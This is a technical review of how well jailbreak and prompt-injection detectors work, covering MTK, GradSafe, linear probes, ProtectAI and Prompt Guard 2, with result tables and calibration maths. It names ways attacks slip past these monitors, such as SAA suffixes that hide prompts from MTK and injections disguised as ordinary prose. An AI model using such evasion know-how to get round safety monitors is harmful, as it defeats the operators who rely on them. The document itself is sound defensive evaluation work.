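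MTK, the newest of the four detectors, tracks a prompt through all the layers of the model. GradSafe pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure", computes the gradient and compares it with the gradients of known unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect measures how closely the hidden states align with a direction associated with refusals. The linear probe is a logistic regression on the activations of one layer. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested windowed perplexity, a simple baseline that flags text to which the model assigns low probability.

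The models are Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, all from 2023 or 2024. The attacks are published prompts that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often. Tehabsim and colleagues ran GradSafe in its official configuration only on Llama-2 and ported GradSafe to the other models themselves. They also used an adapted version of HiddenDetect, which its developers designed for models that read images as well as text. The results are therefore not a fair ranking of the detectors.

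### How MTK scores a prompt

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, USENIX Security, 2026) presents MTK, which compares each prompt with a *reference bank* of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. The malicious prompts are plain harmful requests, so MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks.

At each layer, MTK takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token and sorts the 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from it. It then averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign prompts. By the formula of Tehabsim and colleagues, this average for prompt $p$ at layer $\ell$ is

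$$\bar r_\ell(p)=5.5+\frac{m_1+m_2+\dots+m_{10}}{10}$$

where $m_j$ is the number of malicious reference prompts closer to $p$ than its $j$-th nearest benign one. If the ten nearest reference prompts are all benign, every $m_j$ is 0 and the average rank is 5.5, the lowest possible value. If three malicious prompts are closer than any benign one and no others come between the ten, the average is 8.5.

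For Llama-2-7B this gives 32 numbers, one per layer. An *isolation forest* then scores how unusual this sequence is compared with those of benign prompts. It divides the benign sequences with random splits, and a new sequence scores high if only a few splits separate it from the rest.

MTK's isolation forest reacts to anything unusual, so a high score means that a prompt is atypical, not necessarily malicious. Zhang and colleagues expected jailbreaks to stand out because they lie near malicious prompts in some layers and near benign ones in others. But Tehabsim and colleagues found that, on three of the four models, prompts from one attack family, SAA, had fewer malicious neighbours than ordinary benign prompts did.

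### Published results for MTK

Zhang and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.940 for MTK over ten attacks and four models. It had the highest AUROC of the eight detectors compared in 31 of the 40 attack-model combinations. On Llama-2, it caught 95% of GCG attacks with an FPR of 5% on ordinary benign prompts and 2% on *pseudo-malicious* prompts, which are harmless but contain alarming words. When Zhang and colleagues optimised attacks against MTK, it caught 76% of them on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna. Four other detectors caught at most 28% of the attacks optimised against them.

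The test data for these results share sources with the reference bank, although Zhang and colleagues write that the two come from different datasets. OR-Bench supplied 200 of the bank's benign prompts as well as the pseudo-malicious test prompts. Dolly supplied another 300 of the bank's benign prompts as well as the ordinary benign test prompts. Both FPRs are therefore in-domain results. The bank also holds 100 of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests, and Zhang and colleagues built their jailbreaks from AdvBench, so some of the disguised requests in the test may be in the bank in plain form.

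Zhang and colleagues give results at lower FPRs only for GCG. MTK's TPR against GCG was 93% at an FPR of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. Other researchers already build on MTK. For example, *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor for unseen attack sources.

### Setting a threshold from benign scores

Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold from benign prompts alone. Let $C$ be a set of benign calibration prompts, $s(x)$ the detector's score for prompt $x$, and $\alpha$ the false-positive budget, the FPR that the operator is willing to accept. The threshold is

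$$\tau_\alpha=Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x):x\in C\}\big)$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the quantile that a share $\alpha$ of the scores exceed. With 200 calibration prompts and a budget of 5%, ten of the 200 score above the threshold.

An operator can do this without any attack examples. However, the budget holds only for benign prompts that resemble those in $C$. On other benign prompts, the *realised* FPR may be much higher or lower.

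### Thresholds that fail on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues first calibrated all five detectors on 200 prompts from the instruction dataset Dolly, allowing a false-positive rate of up to 5%. They then applied the thresholds to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which real users typed into an online chatbot. The table gives the actual false-positive rates.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
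|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

For MTK, the actual FPR was 2.3 to 5.4 times the budget. A threshold based on only 200 prompts is imprecise, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would rarely push the FPR above about 9%, and 16 of the 20 figures exceed that. The FPR was also high on WildChat, a collection of logged ChatGPT conversations. It was above 5% in 19 of 20 cases, and removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

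A larger calibration set would not have fixed this. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, its FPR on other ToxicChat prompts was lower than with the Dolly threshold. MTK and the linear probe may give Dolly prompts low scores partly because their reference data includes Dolly prompts. But windowed perplexity has no reference data, and its FPR was above 12% on every model, so real users' prompts must differ from Dolly in other ways too.

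Calibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's FPR on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its mean TPR over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. On Llama-2, MTK caught 39 of 42 GCG prompts with the Dolly threshold, close to the 95% that Zhang and colleagues report, and 18 with the ToxicChat threshold. An operator could therefore have roughly the published TPR or the published FPR on this traffic, but not both. Zhang and colleagues' 95% TPR at 5% FPR comes from an experiment with Dolly, separate from their main comparison of detectors, in which they calibrated on part of a validation set and used ToxicChat prompts as benign examples.

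Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) found an even larger calibration failure in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, when they applied GradSafe to whole conversations with Llama-3.1-8B. A threshold calibrated on synthetic benign conversations flagged more than 90% of real ones from WildChat. The synthetic conversations were polished and mostly two turns long. The detector scores a conversation by its highest-scoring part, so longer conversations have more chances to exceed the threshold, and length alone probably caused some of these false alarms. AUROC also fell from 0.98 to 0.76, so a new threshold would solve only part of the problem.

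### High AUROC, few detections

The next table gives MTK's AUROC and TPR for each attack family, with the threshold calibrated on ToxicChat at a budget of 5%.

| Attack family | Method | Prompts | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | template plus a suffix from random search | 500 | 0.942 / 11.4% | 0.918 / 0.2% | 0.981 / 100.0% | 0.850 / 2.6% |
| Zulu | translation into Zulu | 500 | 0.902 / 3.4% | 0.975 / 75.2% | 0.958 / 68.8% | 0.866 / 10.8% |
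| AutoDAN | evolved templates | 500 | 0.969 / 93.6% | 0.984 / 95.6% | 0.925 / 10.8% | 0.961 / 74.4% |
| GCG | suffix from a gradient search | 42 or 500 | 0.914 / 42.9% | 0.991 / 95.2% | 0.978 / 87.6% | 0.985 / 92.2% |
| DrAttack | request split into pieces | 500 | 0.922 / 58.4% | 0.960 / 86.2% | 0.928 / 12.4% | 0.957 / 78.8% |
| IJP | jailbreaks collected online | 80 | 0.981 / 96.3% | 0.982 / 93.8% | 0.985 / 93.8% | 0.936 / 72.5% |
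| JailJudge | prompts from a jailbreak benchmark | 500 | 0.895 / 54.8% | 0.976 / 87.6% | 0.918 / 55.0% | 0.923 / 51.2% |
| PAIR | rewriting by a second model | 500 | 0.936 / 76.8% | 0.956 / 82.8% | 0.977 / 90.6% | 0.939 / 72.6% |
| TAP | tree search over rewrites | 50 | 0.944 / 80.0% | 0.975 / 92.0% | 0.955 / 82.0% | 0.946 / 82.0% |
| PAP (GPT-3.5) | persuasion | 19 | 0.949 / 73.7% | 0.953 / 68.4% | 0.913 / 36.8% | 0.866 / 52.6% |
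| PAP (GPT-4) | persuasion | 44 | 0.951 / 68.2% | 0.958 / 72.7% | 0.940 / 59.1% | 0.867 / 47.7% |
| PAP (Llama-2) | persuasion | 37 | 0.916 / 24.3% | 0.922 / 40.5% | 0.860 / 32.4% | 0.845 / 27.0% |
| Mean | | | 0.935 / 57.0% | 0.962 / 74.2% | 0.943 / 60.8% | 0.912 / 55.4% |

AUROC predicts the TPRs poorly. On Llama-2, SAA has a higher AUROC than JailJudge (0.942 against 0.895), but MTK catches 11.4% of SAA prompts and 54.8% of JailJudge prompts. The attacks MTK misses also differ between models. It catches nearly all AutoDAN prompts on the two Llama models but only 10.8% on Mistral.

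Some of the families are small. The 73.7% for PAP written by GPT-3.5 is 14 of 19 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The TPRs below 20% all come from families of 500 prompts. The mean gives the 19 PAP prompts written by GPT-3.5 the same weight as 500 AutoDAN prompts, and three of its twelve families are versions of PAP. The mean summarizes the experiment reasonably well but doesn't predict how many attacks MTK would catch in use.

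### A sketch of the score distributions

Two attack families can have the same AUROC but different score distributions. If 1,000 benign prompts are sorted from lowest to highest score, all of family A's attacks might score just above the 940th prompt. In family B, 88% of the attacks might score above every benign prompt and the other 12% in the middle of the benign scores.

| Family | Where the attacks score | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 7% FPR |
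|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | just above 94% of benign prompts | 0.94 | 0% | 100% |
| B | 88% above all benign prompts, 12% at the median | 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.94 | 88% | 88% |

At a 5% false-alarm budget, the 50 highest-scoring benign prompts set the threshold. Family A's attacks outscore nearly all benign prompts, so the family's AUROC is high, but every attack scores below those 50.

More generally, an attack that the detector misses at FPR $\alpha$ outscores at most a share $1-\alpha$ of benign prompts, while one that it catches outscores at most all of them. AUROC is therefore at most $\text{TPR}+(1-\text{TPR})(1-\alpha)$, and rearranging gives

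$$\text{TPR}\;\ge\;\frac{\text{AUROC}-(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

A detector with an AUROC as high as 0.95 could therefore miss every attack at an FPR of 5%, and one with an AUROC as high as 0.99 could miss every attack at an FPR of 1%.

SAA on Llama-2 is close to family A. MTK caught 11.4% of its prompts at a realised FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Those rates correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms on 500 benign prompts. The scores of 443 SAA prompts therefore fall in a narrow range that contains only 11 benign prompts, so a slightly different sample of calibration prompts could change the TPR a great deal.

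If benign and attack scores both followed normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.942 would imply a TPR of about 72% at an FPR of 5%, which is very different from the actual result. The same calculation for JailJudge gives 55%, almost exactly what MTK achieved. AUROC can therefore predict TPR well for one family and badly for another, and an operator can't tell in advance how well it will do so for a new family.

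MTK's formula may explain the concentration. SAA prompts have unusually few malicious neighbours on Llama-2. But the average rank can't fall below 5.5, so a prompt can be only slightly more "benign" than typical benign prompts, and its score may be somewhat unusual but never extreme. Tehabsim and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Privacy researchers had already encountered the same problem with attacks that infer whether a record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) recommends reporting TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1%. One well-known attack had a TPR of 0% at that FPR.

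### The same suffix on 850 requests

The 500 SAA prompts all contain the same request and differ mainly in their suffixes. This could explain why their scores are so similar, and the low TPR might apply only to that request. To test this, Tehabsim and colleagues put 850 different harmful requests into the SAA template, each with one of the published suffixes. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, so the original result was not specific to one request. On Mistral it caught 99.9%.

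Removing the suffix raised the TPR to 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3. On those models the suffix evidently hides the attack from MTK, although nobody designed it to. On Vicuna the TPR rose only to 6.7%, so the template itself must be hard for MTK to detect there.

Some of the new prompts may not work as attacks, because Tehabsim and colleagues did not re-optimise the suffixes for the new requests. Throughout the study, TPR measures the share of attack prompts that a detector flags, and some of the prompts it misses may do no harm. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 responses that HarmBench's automatic grader had counted as harmful, only three contained harmful content that someone could act on.

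### One false alarm in a hundred

A false-alarm budget of 5% is high for a busy service, since it allows 50,000 false alarms per million benign prompts. The next table compares mean TPR over the twelve families at budgets of 1% and 5%, with all thresholds calibrated on ToxicChat.

| Detector | Llama-2 (1% / 5%) | Llama-3 (1% / 5%) | Mistral (1% / 5%) | Vicuna (1% / 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% / 57.0% | 17.4% / 74.2% | 16.0% / 60.8% | 36.9% / 55.4% |
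| GradSafe | 22.0% / 69.7% | 20.0% / 64.6% | 17.8% / 35.0% | 21.3% / 41.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% / 48.8% | 1.2% / 8.5% | 0.8% / 9.4% | 26.8% / 52.9% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% / 70.5% | 41.6% / 68.3% | 28.6% / 50.6% | 18.8% / 40.3% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% / 25.2% | 16.0% / 23.3% | 12.3% / 21.3% | 8.5% / 12.1% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the highest detection rate was 41.6%, achieved by the linear probe on Llama-3 with a mean AUROC of 0.938. On the same model, MTK had the highest mean AUROC in the study, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks. Choosing a detector by AUROC would therefore have led to more missed attacks at this false-alarm rate.

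Windowed perplexity has a mean AUROC of only 0.574 on Llama-2, yet it catches more attacks than MTK at a 1% false-alarm rate, mostly because it flags every SAA prompt. SAA suffixes are highly improbable text. MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and the linear probe all miss every SAA prompt at that rate. Without SAA, the average detection rate is about 10% for perplexity and 14% for MTK. Tehabsim and colleagues suggest using perplexity alongside other detectors, which makes sense for attacks with garbled suffixes but would do little against fluent ones.

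The results at 1% are less precise than those at 5%. About ten of the 1,000 calibration prompts determine each threshold, and the realised FPRs range from 0.4% to 2.0%. MTK's 36.9% on Vicuna, by far its best result, comes with an FPR of 2.0%. Labelling errors also matter more at 1%. A few real attacks mislabelled as benign in the calibration set would probably get high scores and raise the threshold, making the TPRs too low.

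In 11 of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a model, the detector caught less than 20% of at least one family of 50 or more prompts at a false-alarm budget of 5%, despite an AUROC of at least 0.85. Without SAA the count is nine, and Zulu accounts for eight of those. This gap between AUROC and TPR therefore occurs in different kinds of detector, but much of the evidence comes from SAA and Zulu.

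### A probe chosen by cross-validation

Tehabsim and colleagues trained the linear probe on MTK's 1,600 reference prompts and chose its layer by stratified five-fold cross-validation on the same prompts. The probe scored well in cross-validation, but all the attacks in those folds were plain harmful requests, so the results could not show which layer works best on jailbreaks.

The probe had trained on no jailbreaks, but it transferred substantially to the twelve families, with a mean AUROC ranging from 0.881 on Mistral to 0.950 on Llama-2. Its failures were concentrated in certain families. On Llama-3, its AUROC on SAA was 0.586, not much better than guessing, and it caught none of the SAA prompts at either false-alarm budget. Unlike MTK, which also failed on SAA, the probe did not reliably score these attacks above benign prompts, so changing the threshold would not fix the failure at an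 acceptable FPR.

Tehabsim and colleagues do not report results for other layers, so it is unclear whether a different layer would have worked better. Choosing the layer on left-out families would require some jailbreaks, because all the malicious prompts in the bank are plain requests.

### Replacing part of the reference bank

MTK's formula depends on the malicious prompts in its bank, so changing them can change what the detector catches. To test this, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the bank's 800 malicious prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests from the original source, PKU-SafeRLHF. They refitted the isolation forest and recalibrated the threshold each time. The table gives the TPR on SAA and the mean TPR on the other eleven families, averaged over three banks.

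| Replacement | Llama-2 (SAA / others) | Llama-3 (SAA / others) | Mistral (SAA / others) | Vicuna (SAA / others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| SAA-shaped prompts | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100.0% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100.0% / 49.2% |

On Llama-3, the TPR on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the control had no effect. By the formula, if all 200 new prompts are closer to an SAA attack than any benign prompt is, every $m_j$ is at least 200 and the average rank is at least 205.5. An isolation forest can easily separate an average rank that high from the usual benign values, which explains the rise.

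But mean TPR for the other families fell by about 6 points on Llama-3, 7 on Vicuna and 38 on Mistral, where even detection of SAA got worse. On Llama-2 it fell by about 5 points, but the control lowered it by slightly more, so the SAA-shaped prompts probably didn't cause the drop.

The losses have at least two possible causes. Removing 200 ordinary requests from the bank may have left the other families with fewer malicious neighbours, or some benign prompts may have received higher scores and raised the threshold. Adding the 200 prompts without removing any would help to separate these explanations.

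SAA is also no longer a new family once its template is in the bank. The 100% on Llama-3 and Vicuna shows that an operator can quickly update MTK to recognise a known attack, but it is no reason to expect better results on the next unknown one.

Three entries in the Llama-2 bank were leftover formatting from PKU-SafeRLHF, and they often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 random banks, AUROC on SAA rose with the number of such entries (rank correlation 0.83), and replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered AUROC. These entries had little to do with the low TPR at a 5% false-alarm rate.

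### How the released seeds rank

The random seed in MTK's released code determines the reference bank, the sample of test attacks and the isolation forest. The September 2026 release sets a different seed for each model. Tehabsim and colleagues compared each released seed with others, ranking 50 runs per model by mean AUROC over the families. The released seed came second for Llama-2 and first for Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. Four seeds picked at random would do this well about once in a million tries.

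Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why Zhang and colleagues chose these seeds. The released results are close to the best that MTK can achieve in this test, not typical ones. The gap between the released and typical results is small for mean AUROC, which varies little between seeds, but it can be very large for a single family. On Mistral, MTK caught every SAA prompt with the released seed, but its median TPR on SAA over the 50 runs was 30.3%, with a range of 0% to 100%. The range was the same when Tehabsim and colleagues changed only the reference bank and kept the test prompts and the forest fixed. Every run had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with a TPR below 20%.

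The MTK paper's own results may reflect similar choices. Zhang and colleagues tested banks of different sizes on three attacks against Llama-2. Mean AUROC was 0.838 with 200 prompts per class, 0.938 with 800 (the default), 0.912 with 1,200 and 0.906 with 1,600. They describe performance as robust above 800, but it falls at both larger sizes. There is no obvious reason for a larger bank to do worse, so the 800-prompt bank may have done well by chance.

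Trying many seeds is legitimate if the seed is chosen on separate data from those used to report results. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes for Google DeepMind with many seeds to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found large differences between seeds, which let them find probes that did better on both validation and test data. The training, validation and test sets shared no prompts. They also drew validation and test data from different distributions, so that no threshold was tuned to the test distribution. The equivalent for MTK would be to choose the seed on some attack families and report the TPR on the rest.

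## Released prompt-injection detectors on unfamiliar inputs

Companies can download finished detectors, usually without knowing exactly what data the detectors were trained on. Outside researchers have tested several on inputs the makers did not choose. The detectors mostly recognise openly worded jailbreaks, but they miss most injected instructions that contain nothing harmful, and they often flag harmless text about security. Meta reports much better results for its own detector, partly because it tests the detector on a narrower task.

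### A threshold carried over from direct prompts

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas tested ProtectAI's detector and both sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (86 million and 22 million parameters). Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the 399 benign prompts in Deepset's collection of direct injections, then applied that threshold unchanged to the whole Deepset collection and four new ones.

Two of the new collections use short emails and tables from BIPIA, with an instruction added at the end. *Harmful* instructions insert scams or misinformation. *Hijack* instructions contain nothing harmful but change what the model does, for instance by making it answer in emoji or base64. The other two are a public set of jailbreaks and NotInject, which consists of benign prompts with words typical of injections. Each table cell gives the share of attacks missed, then the share of benign inputs flagged.

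| Collection | Attacks | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset, direct | 263 | 54.8% / 1.0% | 53.2% / 1.0% | 83.7% / 1.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 396 | 13.6% / 1.3% | 1.0% / 16.6% | 8.3% / 19.6% |
| BIPIA, harmful | 60 | 65.0% / 39.7% | 21.7% / 14.5% | 90.0% / 2.7% |
| BIPIA, hijack | 150 | 69.3% / 39.7% | 69.3% / 14.5% | 96.7% / 2.7% |
| NotInject | 0 | – / 46.0% | – / 19.2% | – / 13.0% |

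The miss rates range from 1% to 97%, and the change of dataset alone does not explain the pattern. All three detectors missed more than half of the attacks in the collection used to set their thresholds, but few of the jailbreaks in a new collection. Biswas also trained a classifier to tell Deepset's attacks from those in each new collection. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 every time, even for the jailbreaks that the detectors mostly caught, so how different the attacks look is a poor guide to how many a detector will miss.

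False alarms matter as much as missed attacks. ProtectAI's detector flagged 39.7% of the clean BIPIA documents but only 30.7% of those with a hijack instruction, which is worse than guessing. When Biswas reset the thresholds to flag 1% of the clean documents, ProtectAI's detector missed at least 98% of both the harmful injections and the hijacks. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 68.3% of the harmful injections and 96.0% of the hijacks. Prompt Guard 2's 21.7% miss rate in the table therefore depended on flagging many more clean documents than the intended 1%. Thresholds for detectors that read a model's internal signals transferred just as badly to real users' prompts.

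Many of the missed attacks would have worked. Biswas gave all 210 injections to the open model Qwen2.5-7B with no other defence, and 41% succeeded. Of the successful injections, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 60%, ProtectAI's detector missed 64%, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97%. The attacks the detectors caught were not clearly more dangerous than those they missed.

Some hijack instructions may not deserve to count as attacks. Biswas removed BIPIA's ordinary tasks, such as recommending a book, because a detector may be right to let them through, but kept translation requests, which were the hijacks that the two larger detectors missed most often. Whether such a request is an attack depends on who wrote it, and the detectors receive only the text.

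### How confident the misses are

Biswas proposes a measure called *severity* for how confidently a detector treats missed attacks as benign. Let $p_i$ be the detector's estimated probability that input $i$ is an attack, and let $M$ be the set of attacks that score below the threshold $t$. Severity is

$$S=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}(1-p_i)$$

If a detector misses three attacks with scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.009, their average score is 0.004, so the severity is 0.996. In Biswas's tests, severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 whenever a detector missed at least ten attacks, regardless of its miss rate. Biswas concludes that a low score on an unfamiliar input is no assurance that the input is safe.

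That conclusion is sound, but the severity figures support it less than they seem to. A missed attack scores below $t$ by definition, so severity is always above $1-t$. The thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so severity had to be above 0.972 for every detector and above 0.996 for the larger Prompt Guard 2. Biswas acknowledges this limit and points out that, on average, the missed attacks scored below the thresholds by a factor of two to about thirty.

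Severity also depends on the scale of the scores. Squaring every score and the threshold would leave all verdicts unchanged but raise the severity. The measure therefore matters mainly when someone reads the score as a probability or when a system sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer.

Biswas argues that such a review would not recover the dangerous misses, because the detector isn't uncertain about them. Results for a fourth detector, Qwen2.5-7B prompted to act as a judge, suggest otherwise. It had a severity of 1.000 on every collection of attacks and missed 80.5% of the hijacks, yet its AUROC on the hijacks was 0.909. These figures imply that a missed hijack outscored a random clean document about 89% of the time, although both scores were close to zero. Lowering the threshold, or reviewing the highest-scoring inputs below the current one, would catch many of these attacks.

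Review would help the larger Prompt Guard 2 much less. In the same calculation, its missed hijacks outscored clean documents only about half the time, so their scores barely separated them from harmless inputs. Severity was almost the same for both detectors, so it doesn't show whether a detector has a badly placed threshold or fails to recognise attacks.

### A small calibration error can hide missed attacks

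A detector is *calibrated* if its scores match the actual frequency of attacks. For example, a fifth of the inputs that score 0.2 should be attacks. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts the inputs into bins by score:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of inputs in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of inputs, $\text{conf}_b$ is the average score in the bin, and $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of its inputs that are attacks. On BIPIA's harmful injections, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an error of 0.062 when attacks and benign documents were pooled, but 0.907 on the attacks alone.

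The difference comes from the mix of inputs. The collection has 60 attacks and 778 clean documents, so attacks make up 7.2% of it. The attacks' average score was about 0.093, or 0.907 below the correct label of 1. Multiplying 0.907 by 7.2% gives 0.065, close to the pooled figure. If only one input in a thousand were an attack, the same low scores would add less than 0.001 to the pooled error. A detector can therefore seem almost perfectly calibrated on realistic traffic while giving most attacks a score near zero.

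The 0.907 measures only how far the attack scores are from 1, so Biswas goes too far in describing it as miscalibration. A detector that gave every input in this collection a score of 0.072, the share of inputs that are attacks, would be useless but perfectly calibrated, and its error on the attacks alone would be 0.928. The 0.907 also doesn't measure how many attacks get through. Prompt Guard 2 caught 78.3% of these attacks at its threshold of 0.004.

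### Harmful content and injection structure

Biswas investigated why the detectors missed the hijacks by testing them on harmful instructions and harmlessly worded hijacks, presenting each kind both alone and inside a document. A detector that recognises injections should score instructions higher when they are inside a document, while one that reacts to harmful content should score harmful instructions higher wherever they appear. The table gives the average scores.

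| Detector | Hijack, alone | Hijack, in a document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

None of the detectors responded usefully to injection structure. The surrounding document lowered the average score in five of the six comparisons, and the score stayed near zero in the sixth.

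Biswas concludes that the detectors react to harmful content. This fits the larger Prompt Guard 2, which scored harmful instructions far above hijacks in both settings. But ProtectAI's detector gave lone hijacks more than twice the score of lone harmful instructions. It seems to react to the form of a bare command and to miss that form when ordinary text surrounds the command.

In a further test, Biswas surrounded the same hijack instructions with 600 characters of either a coherent document or neutral padding. ProtectAI's detector scored them 0.007 on average in the document and 0.600 in the padding, so length alone can't explain the drop. An attacker can exploit this by making an injection read like ordinary prose.

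The experiment used one source of documents and always put the instruction at the end. Many of the BIPIA inputs are also very short, with a median of 19 tokens. Longer documents with instructions in different places would better test the detectors on the kind of text an email assistant reads.

### Harmless prompts about security

Shire and Kim's *PIDS-Bench* (2026) focuses on false alarms. They fine-tuned a detector from DeBERTa, a small language model that ProtectAI and Meta also use as a starting point. On a held-out test set, with all paraphrases of a prompt kept on the same side of the split, the detector had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged only 1.2% of benign prompts.

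They then tested it on 872 harmless prompts from three public collections, chosen because they mention subjects such as security, system prompts or instructions. The detector flagged 31.4% of them, and 48.1% of another 600 harmless prompts that Shire and Kim wrote to resemble attacks. These sets were designed to contain many difficult cases, so the results don't predict the FPR on ordinary traffic. The results should concern a company more if its users discuss software security.

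Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. With F1 kept at 0.95 or above, the lowest FPR on the public prompts averaged 22.6% over five training runs. In the run Shire and Kim examined in detail, about a third of all the difficult benign prompts scored 0.9 or higher, so the detector produced false alarms with the same high confidence as Biswas's detectors showed in their misses.

Extra training data helped only with similar prompts. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts about security to the training set, written in much the same way as the 600 in the test. The FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the 600 but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts, so testing on the 600 alone would have missed the remaining problem.

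One cause is the form of the prompts. The detector flagged 59.1% of the public prompts that assigned a role, set up a fictional scene or told the model to execute a command, and 24.7% of the rest. The FPR also varied with the source of the prompts. It was 37.0% on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, but 4.7% on Dolly.

The training data may also have contributed to the false alarms. GPT-4o-mini had rewritten every benign training prompt, while about half of the attacks apparently kept their original wording. A detector could have learned that text without GPT-4o-mini's style is more likely to be an attack. This can't be the whole explanation, because false alarms were rare on Dolly. Training on benign prompts in their original wording would show how much the rewriting matters.

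Released detectors had related problems at their default threshold of 0.5. ProtectAI's detector caught 85.8% of the attacks in the ordinary test set but flagged 21.6% of the 1,472 difficult benign prompts. The larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15.2% of the benign prompts but caught only 36.9% of the attacks. Its low TPR is probably due in part to the default threshold, which is more than a hundred times the 0.004 threshold that gave a 1% FPR on Deepset's prompts.

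ProtectAI's detector and Prompt Guard 2 both flagged more benign text when its format changed. Shire and Kim wrapped harmless prompts in JSON, padded them with other text or added a prefix that looked like a system prompt. ProtectAI's detector flagged 45.3% of the altered prompts, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 33.2%, and Shire and Kim's own detector flagged 81.1%. Tool output often arrives as JSON, so these false positives could be a serious problem for agents.

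### Three tests with different results

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, show that the choice of test can change which detector seems best. They trained several detectors on only 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench (another set of harmful requests, with benign counterparts) and Deepset. They then ran three out-of-distribution tests. The first combines HarmBench's harmful requests with benign instructions from Alpaca, the second combines prompt injections with NotInject, and the third is the Qualifire dataset. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 5%, averaged over three training splits.

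| Detector | In-domain | HarmBench and Alpaca | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 62.5% | 27.8% | 54.5% | 15.5% |
| Sentence embeddings | 71.4% | 41.5% | 9.6% | 23.6% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 95.7% | 58.3% | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 94.5% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| ProtectAI | 27.4% | 20.6% | 0.3% | 33.3% |

ProtectAI's detector, which Akinrele and Gowda did not retrain, was the best of the five on Qualifire and by far the worst on the test with NotInject. On that test it caught one attack in 339 at an FPR of 5%, and none at 1%. This agrees with Biswas's finding that the detector wrongly flags many NotInject prompts. Keeping those false alarms to 5% requires a threshold so high that almost no attack reaches it.

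The simple word-frequency detector surprisingly outperformed RoBERTa, a larger neural model, on the NotInject test. Akinrele and Gowda suggest that the attacks in this test contain distinctive vocabulary. DeBERTa's result of 60.0% varied too much across the three splits for a close comparison, with a standard deviation of 36.9 percentage points.

Calibration is unlikely to explain much of the poor performance at low FPRs, although Akinrele and Gowda attribute it to that. They read each TPR from the ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the scores, so recalibrating the scores without changing their order would not change any figure in the table. The detectors must have ranked many benign prompts above the attacks. Results in use could be worse than those in the table, because an operator would have to choose a threshold in advance.

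### Meta's tests of Prompt Guard

Meta's early figures were much higher. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), it tested the first Prompt Guard on jailbreaks and benign prompts from outside the training data. The detector caught 97.5% of the jailbreaks with an FPR of 3.9%, and 71.4% of indirect injections with an FPR of 1%. The benign examples in the indirect-injection test were similar texts without the injection, so the detector could not rely on document type to tell them apart.

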